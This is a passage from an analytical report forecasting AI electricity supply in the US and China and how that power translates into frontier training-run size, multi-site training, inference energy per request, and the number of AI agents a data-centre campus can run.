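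This flexibility costs little. At H100 rental rates, the example campus would lose about $30 million a year in output. The 22 hours is also only a quarter of the time that Newkirk and colleagues' training site can sensibly go without full power.

Some of the claims made for the study go too far. Mother Jones (2025) quotes Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations, who said it proved the country could have 100 gigawatts more data centres "by doing absolutely nothing". He was launching a company to promote flexible demand at the time. Data-centre owners would have to write software to slow jobs on command, or install batteries, and sign contracts that let the utility call for cuts. Ostrovsky says that if this were easy, they would already be doing it. One reason they aren't is that nobody pays them to. CSIS points out that markets reward power producers for cutting output when there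 is too much power, but have no matching arrangement to reward large customers for cutting their use when there is too little.

Location may matter more, because the 76 gigawatts is a national total and developers cluster their sites. The study that HEC Paris describes found planned capacity in only 136 counties, about 4% of US counties, with 60% of that capacity in the top 20. Spare capacity on the grid in Nebraska doesn't help a site in Northern Virginia. But even a third of the estimate would be about 25 gigawatts, more than US data centres drew on average in 2024.

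### Whether power is the bottleneck

Well-informed people disagree about how much power supply will constrain AI. CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, and reports that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power for chips they already had. Goldman Sachs has warned that the grid could severely limit the industry's growth (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic, which needs the power itself, estimated in 2025 that the US AI sector would require at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and called this a significant challenge. But *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI essay by Ho, Edelman and colleagues, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, says American supply will "probably" keep up.

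The two sides accept most of the same facts but disagree about how fast power supply grows when buyers offer to pay more. CSIS cites xAI's rented generators as evidence of how bad the wait for grid power has become, while Ostrovsky cites them as evidence that a company with money can get around that wait.

CSIS bases its argument on firm capacity, the output that grid operators can count on when demand peaks. American generating capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 gigawatts. But much of the growth was wind and solar, which replaced coal plants, and firm capacity stayed flat or fell. CSIS therefore sees almost no spare capacity in the country. This doesn't contradict the Duke estimate, which covers the hours outside the peak.

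CSIS's figures also give a rough estimate of new supply by 2030. The table multiplies the capacity that could come online by the share that PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts towards meeting peak demand. The solar and wind figures assume five years of additions at 2024 rates.

| Source | New capacity (GW) | Share counted | Firm capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 30 to 70 | 78% | 23 to 55 |
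| Solar | 150 | 13% | 20 |
| Wind | 25 | 34% | 8.5 |
| Nuclear restarts and upgrades | 5 | 95% | 5 |
| Total | 210 to 250 | | 56 to 88 |

Smith and colleagues' projection implies that data centres will draw 52 gigawatts more on average in 2030 than in 2024. The new plants in the table could supply that. But Smith and colleagues also infer from grid operators' forecasts that other customers will need another 926 terawatt-hours a year, or 106 gigawatts on average, and the new plants could not supply both. The budget leaves out batteries, which help meet peak demand, and the forecasts for other customers may well be too high, given that total US demand has barely grown since 2007. Delayed coal retirements also help, because new plants don't have to replace coal plants that stay open. In 2023 analysts expected 70 to 100 gigawatts of coal plants to close by 2035.

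History supports Epoch AI's side. American companies built over 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, at least three times as much as the most ambitious current plans for 2030, and stopped only because demand did. Turbine makers can expand their factories again if they believe the orders will last, and AI companies can afford to pay extra for power. It is unclear whether factories that expand in 2026 can deliver turbines in time for 2028.

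Developments since 2024 have so far favoured Epoch AI's view. Capacity at the sites the IEA tracks grew more than eightfold in two years, despite seven-year queues in Virginia. In late 2025, market analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of silicon dies, the bare chips inside each accelerator, was limiting shipments. If buyers had generally been unable to power their accelerators, they would presumably have ordered fewer. Individual companies may still have had accelerators they could not power.

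This record covers an increase of perhaps 40 gigawatts worldwide. Reaching 100 gigawatts in the United States by 2030 would use up the rented turbines and the easy grid connections long before the total was reached. CSIS expected that over 80 gigawatts of American data centres could come online by then and called the power sector's ability to serve them the biggest risk to that forecast. (Its estimate that they would use over 800 terawatt-hours a year is too high, because 80 gigawatts running continuously uses 701.) For 2027 and 2028, a forecaster can reasonably assume that power will delay developers by months and raise their costs. For 2030, 100 gigawatts for American AI looks possible if the gas plans succeed and data centres become flexible, and roughly 60 to 80 seems more likely if only one of those happens.

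### China

China adds power far faster than the United States. Azhar, citing the think tank Ember, reports that China added 355 gigawatts of capacity in 2023, compared with 29 in the United States. The Delaware Valley Journal puts China's additions in 2024 at 429 gigawatts, of which 83% was wind and solar. Less of wind and solar capacity can be relied on at peak demand, but even if all of it is counted at PJM's factor for solar, China gained around 90 gigawatts of firm capacity that year, including the new coal and gas plants. That matches the upper end of the American budget to 2030. Rui Ma, an analyst who toured China's AI centres in 2025, wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given".

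Chinese data centres are much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power, which should rise to 351 megawatts in early 2028. The site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, 7% of Colossus 2's.

The site's power is 18% of Colossus 2's, so it does about two-fifths as much computing per megawatt. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found nearly the same ratio by comparing hardware. Huawei's largest system needs 2.5 times as much power per FLOP as Nvidia's. China can supply the extra electricity. A country that adds ten times as much power capacity could use 2.5 times as much power per FLOP and still add four times as much computing.

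China can't make enough chips to use its advantage in power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it raised production a hundredfold. The Council also calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if the United States allowed their export in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. If each H200 needs as much facility power as an H100, three million would need about 5 gigawatts. China's grid added that much capacity every four or five days in 2024. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips when they can get them, because the software for domestic chips is less reliable.

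For a Chinese training run, a forecaster should start from the number of chips and use power only as a check. That could change if export controls loosened or Chinese chip factories caught up, but even then the power would probably be available within a year or so of the chips. An analyst quoted by Al Jazeera says a modular Huawei data centre takes six months to build, half the minimum for an American equivalent.

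## Converting available power into the largest possible training run

If the largest campus reaches 10 gigawatts by the end of 2030, its owner could train a far larger model than any so far. The model's size would depend on the chips, the length of the run and the share of the company's power that goes to one model. Epoch AI made an estimate from these factors in 2024, which is worth redoing because its inputs are public and several have since changed.

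### From a larger run to the power it needs

Epoch AI started from Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts to supply about 16,000 H100s at 1,700 watts of facility power each. Frontier training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, which would take the largest runs from 4e25 FLOP in 2024 to about 2e29 in 2030. Power would grow more slowly than compute, for the reasons in the middle rows of the table.

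| Step | Assumption | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | 4.1 times a year for six years | × 5,000 |
| More efficient chips | 28% a year for six years | ÷ 4 |
| Lower precision | FP8 instead of FP16 | ÷ 2 |
| Longer training | 20% a year for six years | ÷ 3 |
| Total | 5,000 / 24 | × 208 |

Multiplying 27 megawatts by 208 gives about 5.6 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 gigawatts. Without intermediate rounding, the same growth rates give 4.9 gigawatts.

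Better chips and lower precision reduce the energy the run needs, but longer training only spreads it over more days. At full rated power, Llama 3.1 used about 47 gigawatt-hours in 72 days. The 2030 run would use about 29 terawatt-hours in 216 days, 625 times as much. A developer short of power can therefore train for longer, but will release its model later.

The campus formula matches this estimate. It gives 2e29 FLOP for 5.7 gigawatts, 216 days, 41% utilisation and chips eight times as efficient as the H100 in FP16.

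### From the available power to FLOP

Epoch AI then reversed the calculation to estimate how large a training run the available power would allow. For a single campus in 2030, it assumed 1 to 5 gigawatts. The low end matched Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end matched press reports of a 5-gigawatt campus for OpenAI. It considered more than 10 gigawatts in one area unlikely, because it expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia combined to have about that much by then.

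The estimate for a run spread over several sites started from total American data centre capacity, which was about 40 gigawatts and would reach 90 by 2030 if it grew by 15% a year. Uses other than AI took up 37 gigawatts and would need about 60 by 2030 if they grew by 8% a year. That would leave 30 gigawatts for AI, of which one run might get 26%, or 8 gigawatts.

| | Power in 2030 | Largest run |
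|---|---|---|
| One campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |

Epoch AI gives these ranges as 80% intervals. For one campus, power varies by a factor of 5 but computation varies by a factor of 30. Most of the extra variation in computation comes from the length of the run, which Epoch AI allowed to range from two to nine months. A 5-gigawatt campus would perform about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days and 2e29 FLOP in a little over 300 days.

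The 30 gigawatts for AI is a weak estimate because it is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 gigawatts would be left for AI, and if it grew by 20%, about 60.

AI has grown much faster than this method suggested. AI data centres worldwide had an estimated 40 to 50 gigawatts of capacity in September 2026. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the non-profit energy research organisation EPRI commissioned from Epoch AI, assumes that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. The survey of AI supercomputers cited earlier suggests three-quarters. American AI capacity is therefore 20 to 38 gigawatts, and may already have reached Epoch AI's central estimate for 2030.

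### How much of the power one run can take

Epoch AI arrived at the 26% by assuming that the best-equipped company would have 33% of AI capacity and would use 80% of that capacity for a single training run.

Epoch AI based the company's 33% share on chips, since it had better data on chips than on power. At the start of 2024, Google had the equivalent of 400,000 to 1.4 million H100s, out of a total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. Epoch AI got the 80% for training by assuming that running last year's models takes as much computation as training them did, and that this year's models take four times as much to train. Training then gets four-fifths of the computation. Epoch AI kept the 80% fixed but varied the company's share from 20% to 50%, which puts the result between 16% and 40%.

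Newer figures suggest that both shares are too high for most developers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, about 6% of the world's 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of that year. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. That would be 10% to 15% of the September total and a slightly smaller share of the December total. Google may well have more, but it also has to run its other products and serve its cloud customers.

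The 80% leaves no room for experiments, the smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before committing to a large one. EPRI cites a press report that OpenAI planned to spend $3 billion on training in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing, so half of the planned total was for training. Epoch AI said in 2025 that AI power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference.

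These figures are averages over a year, but a developer can concentrate its power on one run for a few months. It might devote a new cluster entirely to that run and use it for inference afterwards, as Epoch AI envisioned. At its peak, one run can therefore use well over a third of the company's power.

The assumed share of power going to a single run strongly affects the estimate for 2030. If American AI has 100 gigawatts by then, the original 26% allows a run of 26 gigawatts. A company with 33% of that capacity would use 11 gigawatts if it gave a third of its share to one run, and a company with 15% would use 5 gigawatts if it gave the same fraction.

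### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

The EPRI paper forecasts how much power developers will want for their largest run, without modelling in detail whether anyone can supply it. It uses a simple relation between growth rates:

growth in power = growth in computation / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

When computation grows fourfold a year, training duration by 26% and efficiency by 40%, power grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27, a year. This is close to the rate observed since 2018. The paper changes two of these inputs for the years to 2030.

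| Yearly growth | Recent | Forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | about 4 times | 3.6 to 4.9 times |
| Hardware efficiency | 26% to 40% | 33% to 52% |
| Length of run | 26% to 50% | 10% to 20% |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |

The higher efficiency figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years. The forecast comes from repeatedly drawing the three growth rates at random from their ranges and combining them. The median result is growth of 2.6 times a year, and the range in the last row covers the middle 80% of results.

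Power grows faster than before in most of these draws because the length of runs grows more slowly. Many frontier runs already last about 100 days, and another six years of growth at 26% a year would bring them to 400. An earlier analysis that EPRI cites found that no run should last longer than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor could start later, with better chips and methods, and finish at the same time with a better model. If runs can't get much longer, a developer that wants the same growth in computation has to build a larger cluster.

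Growth might instead be slower, and EPRI acknowledges this as a major uncertainty. The power of the largest AI supercomputers, measured directly, has grown by a factor of only 1.95 a year. From the same starting point, growth at that rate would reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2030.

The starting point is also less clear than it looks. The text gives it as about 100 megawatts in early 2025, but the published range follows from the 80 megawatts in an appendix:

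| Power in early 2025 | After five years at 2.2 times | After five years at 2.9 times |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW, the fitted trend | 4.1 GW | 16 GW |
| 100 MW, as in the text | 5.2 GW | 21 GW |
| 150 MW, xAI's Grok 3 | 7.7 GW | 31 GW |

The 80-megawatt figure comes from a trend line through the five largest models at each date, adjusted upwards to represent the leader. Grok 3, the largest run at the time, was well above that line. Starting from a single record would probably overstate the trend, but the table shows that the largest run could exceed the upper end of the forecast.

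Construction has so far kept ahead of the forecast. With growth of 2.6 times a year, the largest run would need about 450 megawatts in late 2026, and the largest site already has around 1.2 gigawatts. That capacity doesn't show that anyone has used all of the power to train one model, because a site can do other work during a training run.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more cautious about the whole period. It finds current trends consistent with continued improvement in AI up to 2030, but considers it plausible that data or energy bottlenecks will slow progress or make it plateau.

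### The estimate with late-2026 inputs

Blackwell performs 2.5e12 FLOP/J in FP16. If efficiency grows by 33% a year, the middle of the historical range, a chip released in 2029 would reach about 1e13 FLOP/J in FP16, or 2e13 in FP8. The 2e29 FLOP training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 would then need 3.3 gigawatts over 216 days, instead of 6 gigawatts.

For the reverse calculation, take a 10-gigawatt campus full of such chips and keep the other inputs from the example campus:

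10 GW × 0.4 × 2e13 FLOP/J × 0.4 × 100 days = 2.8e29 FLOP

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 GW | 5 to 26 GW | 1.4e29 to 7.2e29 |
| Length of run | 100 days | 60 to 270 days | 1.7e29 to 7.5e29 |
| Precision | FP8 | FP16 to FP4 | 1.4e29 to 5.5e29 |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.1e29 to 3.5e29 |
| Chip efficiency in FP8 | 2e13 FLOP/J | 1.7e13 to 2.7e13 | 2.3e29 to 3.7e29 |
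| Share of power reaching the chips | 0.4 | 0.36 to 0.48 | 2.5e29 to 3.3e29 |

Power has the largest effect on the size of the largest possible training run, changing it by a factor of about five, and most of that range comes from the share of capacity that one run gets. The length of the run matters almost as much. The rate of chip improvement, which forecasters often debate, changes the result by a factor of only 1.6 over this period.

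The central value is slightly above the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI projected in 2024, but below the trend in training compute since then. xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of October 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run grew by a factor of 4.2 each year from mid-2025, it would reach about 1.3e30 FLOP by the end of 2030. A developer would need roughly 26 gigawatts for 200 days to train at that scale, so the trend can continue to 2030 only if nearly everything goes well.

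Estimates for nearer dates are firmer because the sites exist or are under construction. A 1.2-gigawatt site full of Blackwell chips could perform 8e27 FLOP in 100 days in FP8, about 17 times the compute used to train Grok 4. In mid-2028, a 2.7-gigawatt site with chips released in 2027 could perform 4e28 FLOP.

### Training one model at distant sites

A 26-gigawatt training run would almost certainly have to use several sites. Whether that works depends on what data the sites have to send each other.

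In data parallelism, the simplest method of training across sites, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data. From that part it calculates a gradient, a list of how much every parameter should change. The sites wait for each other, as chips within one site do, and then all apply the combined gradient. They exchange one number per parameter for each batch, however much computation the batch took.

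Two things slow down the exchange. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes some time to go round the network however good the equipment is. The data also takes time to send, which depends on the bandwidth of the links. Epoch AI combined the two in its 2024 study:

time per exchange = 2 × N × 8 / F + 2 × L

Here N is the number of parameters (at 8 bits each), F is the bandwidth in bits per second, and L is the time a signal takes to go around the network.

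Network delay is a minor problem. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, which is long enough to connect all the major American data-centre regions. Each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so about 240 million updates fit into 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that is enough for a training run of 6e31 FLOP, far more than the available power would allow.

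Bandwidth is a tighter limit, but developers can buy more of it. A single switch of the time handled 51 trillion bits a second. At that rate, exchanging the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds, and the largest possible run would be 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that using several switches per link, together with the improvement expected by 2030, would raise the limit to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP.

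In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* set out a full design for a 10-gigawatt training run. It places 23 data centres beside gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a 4,800-kilometre fibre ring. Together, the data centres would hold 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs and could do 5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation, almost the same total as the campus formula gives.

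The model in the design has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The design works if each exchange takes no more than 5% of the time needed to process a batch:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 1.1 billion |
| Number of updates | 1.8 million |
| Time to process a batch | 4.8 seconds |
| Target for one exchange | 0.25 seconds |
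| Signal delay around the ring | 0.024 seconds |
| Time to send the gradients at 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |

A petabit is a thousand trillion bits, and 6 petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. In the worst case, where no computation happens during an exchange, the run would take five days longer.

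The batch size is the most questionable assumption. Developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because beyond some size the extra data barely improves each update. The figure of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation from published research, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used at most 63 million. With 63-million-token batches, the run would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds. Adding a 0.21-second exchange between sites to each update would lengthen a 100-day run to almost 180 days, unless the sites computed and communicated at the same time.

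Even this would not rule out the design, though it would remove much of the margin that makes distance look unimportant. Five times the bandwidth would cut the exchange to about 0.06 seconds and the extra time to 23 days, and the network would still cost at most about $2 billion.

Google has already trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and NVIDIA has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both used far less than 10 gigawatts.

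The gas plants have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. A data centre beside it would have to use less power during those peaks, and the plant would need fuel all year round. Epoch AI treats the plants as a rough guide to where power might be available and doesn't expect these particular ones to supply it.

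Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power. A network of sites has more ways to fail, needs permits in many places, and might not suit a future training method that requires more communication. Above 10 gigawatts, it expects companies to link several sites. These could still be large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes dividing a 10-gigawatt run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt each.

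A developer may want to link sites sooner than that. According to EPRI, Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need networked clusters of 5 gigawatts by 2027. Five gigawatts is nearly all the power that analysts expect Anthropic to have at the end of 2026.

### Energy lost to waiting

When sites have to wait for each other, their chips keep drawing power. Mehboob, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *PowerScale*, calculated how much energy this can waste. They count the energy of a site in each round of training as

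E = P × (time computing + 0.30 × time communicating + 0.15 × time waiting)

where P is the site's power while it computes. They then emulated 100 sites between 100 and 10,000 miles from a central computer, with each site having between 10% and 100% of its full power available.

In the simplest arrangement, every site sends its update to the central computer and waits for the slowest site. PowerScale instead groups nearby sites into clusters. Sites wait only for others in their own cluster, and each cluster sends a combined update to the central computer whenever it is ready. Clusters also communicate less often as training progresses and the updates get smaller.

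PowerScale reached the same accuracy with 3.9 times less energy than the simplest arrangement, and 2.4 times less than an earlier system that only chooses which sites take part. Since the energy used for computing hardly changed, about three-quarters of the energy in the simplest arrangement must have gone to communication and waiting. Most of the improvement over waiting for every site came without loss of speed. The saving was smaller in a text-prediction test, at 1.65 times.

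These results come from an emulation rather than measurements in a data centre. The main test trained a small image classifier, with assumed values for the power that chips draw while they communicate or wait. Mehboob and colleagues cite 25% to 35% of peak power for waiting GPUs, about twice the 15% they used in their calculation, so the waste could be larger than they found.

The energy used while chips wait would still be small in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. The emulated sites have slow links and very unequal power, so the fast ones wait a long time. Epoch AI's design uses dedicated fibre and gives each site a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity, so that all the sites finish together. If exchanges between sites make the run 5% longer and chips draw 30% of their usual power during them, energy use rises by only 1.5%. A developer that used ordinary network links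 to save money could waste far more energy.

### Whether the largest run is still the right quantity

All these estimates assume that every chip in a training run works on the same update. That describes pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text and other data. Developers now also use a great deal of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating those attempts is closer to inference than to pretraining, and separate sites can do it with little communication between them.

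Epoch AI says that much of the computation in a real 10-gigawatt cluster would go to reinforcement learning and generating training data. It designed its example around pretraining because that is the hardest work to split between distant sites. As the other kinds of work grow, the distance between sites matters less, but it gets harder to say what counts as one run. Training a model might take 5e28 FLOP in total even if no synchronised step used more than a fraction of the developer's chips.

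Experiments raise a similar difficulty. They improve later models without being part of any final run, so a forecaster who counts only the largest run will miss them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, split equally among training, experiments and inference, then training and experiments would each have 4 gigawatts for the whole year. On Blackwell chips in FP8, that is about 1e29 FLOP each, more than twice what the largest campus expected in mid-2028 could do in a 100-day run.

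The largest run is still the right quantity for estimating how much power one site or network of sites must supply at once, but a developer's total computation for training and experiments is a better guide to how fast AI might improve. This total is also less sensitive to the share that goes to a single run, which is the most uncertain input in the calculation. A forecaster can estimate it from the company's total power by subtracting the part used to serve users.

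## Converting available power into AI use

A developer can serve users with whatever power it doesn't use for training and experiments. To estimate how much AI use that power supports, a forecaster divides it by the energy per request, or by the power an agent draws while working on a task. Both figures depend heavily on how many people share the hardware.

### Sharing one reading of the parameters

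A phone's chip reads the model's parameters from memory to write each token for one user. A data centre can group several hundred users into a batch and read the parameters once to write the next token of each user's reply.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 NVL72 rack. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds, however many users share the reading. The rack also has to read each user's key-value cache separately for every token. For a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, the cache takes up 280 megabytes and adds only 0.0005 milliseconds.

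The rack also has to do the arithmetic. For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, this takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user in total. The rack can calculate for one batch while it reads memory for another, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. A batch of B users, each receiving 1,000 tokens, takes

time in milliseconds = the larger of (868 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B)

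A rack of this kind draws about 120 kilowatts, according to the investment guide *AI Infrastructure & Datacenter*. With the campus's allowances for networking, cooling and losses, that becomes about 190 kilowatts of facility power. The formula then gives:

| Users at once | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s for the rack | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | 1.8 J |
| 300 | 980 | 295,000 | 0.65 J |
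| 870 | 770 | 667,000 | 0.29 J |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 | 0.29 J |

Up to about 870 users in a batch, each new user adds output and barely slows replies. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so a larger batch slows everyone's replies without increasing total output.

Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that the hardware reached 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and 30% of its peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost speed. The final estimate is about 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or 0.48 joules per token.

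### What limits the size of a batch

An operator has to stop adding users before replies become too slow. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at a minimum speed. The minimum is 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second, and a system can serve fewer agents at the faster settings. A figure for agents per megawatt therefore means little without the speed at which it was measured. The benchmark counts only the accelerators' power, so a forecaster should apply its results to the 400 megawatts that reach the campus's chips, not to the whole gigawatt.

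Memory separately limits how many conversations the rack can hold. The parameters occupy 0.5 of its 13.4 terabytes, leaving room for the caches of about 46,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens, but only 2,900 of 128,000 tokens. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that memory can fill up while both the arithmetic units and the memory bandwidth are underused. Operators can move some caches to slower memory or solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains, but they have to bring the data back quickly when a conversation resumes.

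Agents put particular strain on memory because they reread their own history at every step. In the sessions that Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays, the average request has about 27,000 input tokens, most of them already cached, while the median output is about 150. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, the seven-day average of token use on the model marketplace OpenRouter was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans as of August 2026; more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. Caching avoids most of the arithmetic, but the cached data still takes up memory, even while an agent waits for a tool to finish.

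Chips have improved faster at running AI agents than their peak speeds suggest. Epoch AI built an index of computing capacity for agents with 262,000 tokens in cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the results, says the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On this index, one GB300, an updated Blackwell chip, does the work of eight H200s from the previous generation. The index measures potential throughput, and a test with the model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted level.

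Nvidia claims a larger gain, with up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on the GB300 as on the H200 at the fastest speed setting. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The next generation should bring a smaller gain, since the Rubin-based VR200 scores 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on Epoch AI's index.

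### Energy per request

Published figures for a short chatbot request range from 0.24 to 0.6 watt-hours. They differ partly because some cover only the accelerator, some the whole server and some the whole data centre, as IntuitionLabs' *AI inference energy joules per task* points out.

Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference* cites Google's August 2025 measurement of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini models. That figure includes servers, idle spare machines and cooling, but not training. OpenAI gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. Mytton objects in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* that OpenAI didn't say which model it measured, what counts as a query, or whether the figure includes cooling and training. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates 0.3 watt-hours, which it describes as erring on the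 high side.

The highest figure, 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, comes from Ostrovsky and includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. If development accounts for about half of that, answering the message takes about 0.3 watt-hours, in line with the other estimates.

Longer answers use far more energy. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, reports estimates by Oviedo and colleagues (2026) of 0.31 watt-hours for a 300-token reply and 3.91 watt-hours for a 5,000-token reply from a reasoning model. The longer reply uses 13 times the energy for 17 times the tokens, so energy per token falls from 3.7 joules to 2.8. Both per-token figures are several times the 0.48 joules calculated for a full Blackwell rack. The rack figure is close to a best case, because a service with older chips, larger models or half-empty batches would use more energy per token.

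Long inputs also raise the energy per output token. The next table divides Epoch AI's estimates of what 48,000 Blackwell racks could produce equally among the racks, and assumes that each rack draws 190 kilowatts. Some racks contain GB300s, which probably draw more, so the energy figures may be a little low.

| Input for 1,000 output tokens | Tokens/s, all racks | Energy per output token | Energy per request |
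|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 0.46 J | 0.13 Wh |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1.5 J | 0.43 Wh |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 18 J | 5.1 Wh |

The last row is too high for most agents because, in Epoch AI's formula, the rack processes the whole input for every request. When most of an agent's history is cached, the rack avoids much of that work.

Direct measurements of coding agents' energy use are scarce. Willison (2026) notes that earlier work focused on single prompts to services such as ChatGPT, and complains that the major AI companies refuse to publish full figures. Usage data allow a rough estimate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At 1.5 to 2.8 joules per token, each employee's use takes 0.4 to 0.8 kilowatt-hours a day, the same energy as 700 to 1,300 short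 chatbot requests.

### Requests and agents on the example campus

At its full 1 gigawatt, the campus uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. That is enough for 40 billion short requests at 0.6 watt-hours each, or about five for every person on Earth. If the requests are for reasoning replies, which use 3.91 watt-hours each, it is enough for about 6 billion.

A campus wouldn't sustain these rates all day. At the average inference draw of about 300 megawatts calculated earlier, it would answer about 12 billion short requests a day.

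Ordinary chat can't account for much of AI's power use. If a billion people each sent ten short messages a day, the messages would use 6 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of 250 megawatts, compared with the tens of gigawatts AI already has.

For an agent that runs all day, the calculation is:

power per agent = energy per token × tokens per second

Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses 100 tokens a second for leading agents. The next table applies both speeds to the energy figures above.

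| Energy per token | Speed | Power per agent | Agents on 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 J (25,000 input tokens) | 35 tokens/s | 54 W | 19 million |
| 1.5 J | 100 tokens/s | 150 W | 6.5 million |
| 2.8 J (Oviedo and colleagues) | 35 tokens/s | 99 W | 10 million |
| 2.8 J | 100 tokens/s | 280 W | 3.6 million |
| 18 J (128,000 input tokens) | 35 tokens/s | 640 W | 1.6 million |
| 18 J | 100 tokens/s | 1,840 W | 540,000 |

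The campus could therefore run between about half a million and 19 million agents. Better caching would raise the numbers in the last two rows, but only up to the memory limit. The campus has room for about 5,200 racks, which could hold 15 million conversations of 128,000 tokens.

Models larger than Kimi K2.6 would lower the number. Epoch AI estimates, in a report summarised in its *Economic impact of AI*, that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models. If AI has 60 to 120 gigawatts by then, that is roughly 0.3 to 3 million frontier agents per gigawatt. 01.me's estimate is lower still, at 6.8 million digital employees worldwide. Spread over the 30 gigawatts of chips sold by the end of 2025, that is about 230,000 per gigawatt, even though each works only 40 hours a week.

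For the most capable models, 0.3 to 3 million per gigawatt is the better working range. The higher numbers apply to smaller models and agents with short histories.

### Testing forecasts of AI workers

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that the leading AI company will run about a million copies of its best model in late 2027. Each copy would run at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, and together they would use about 6% of the company's computation.

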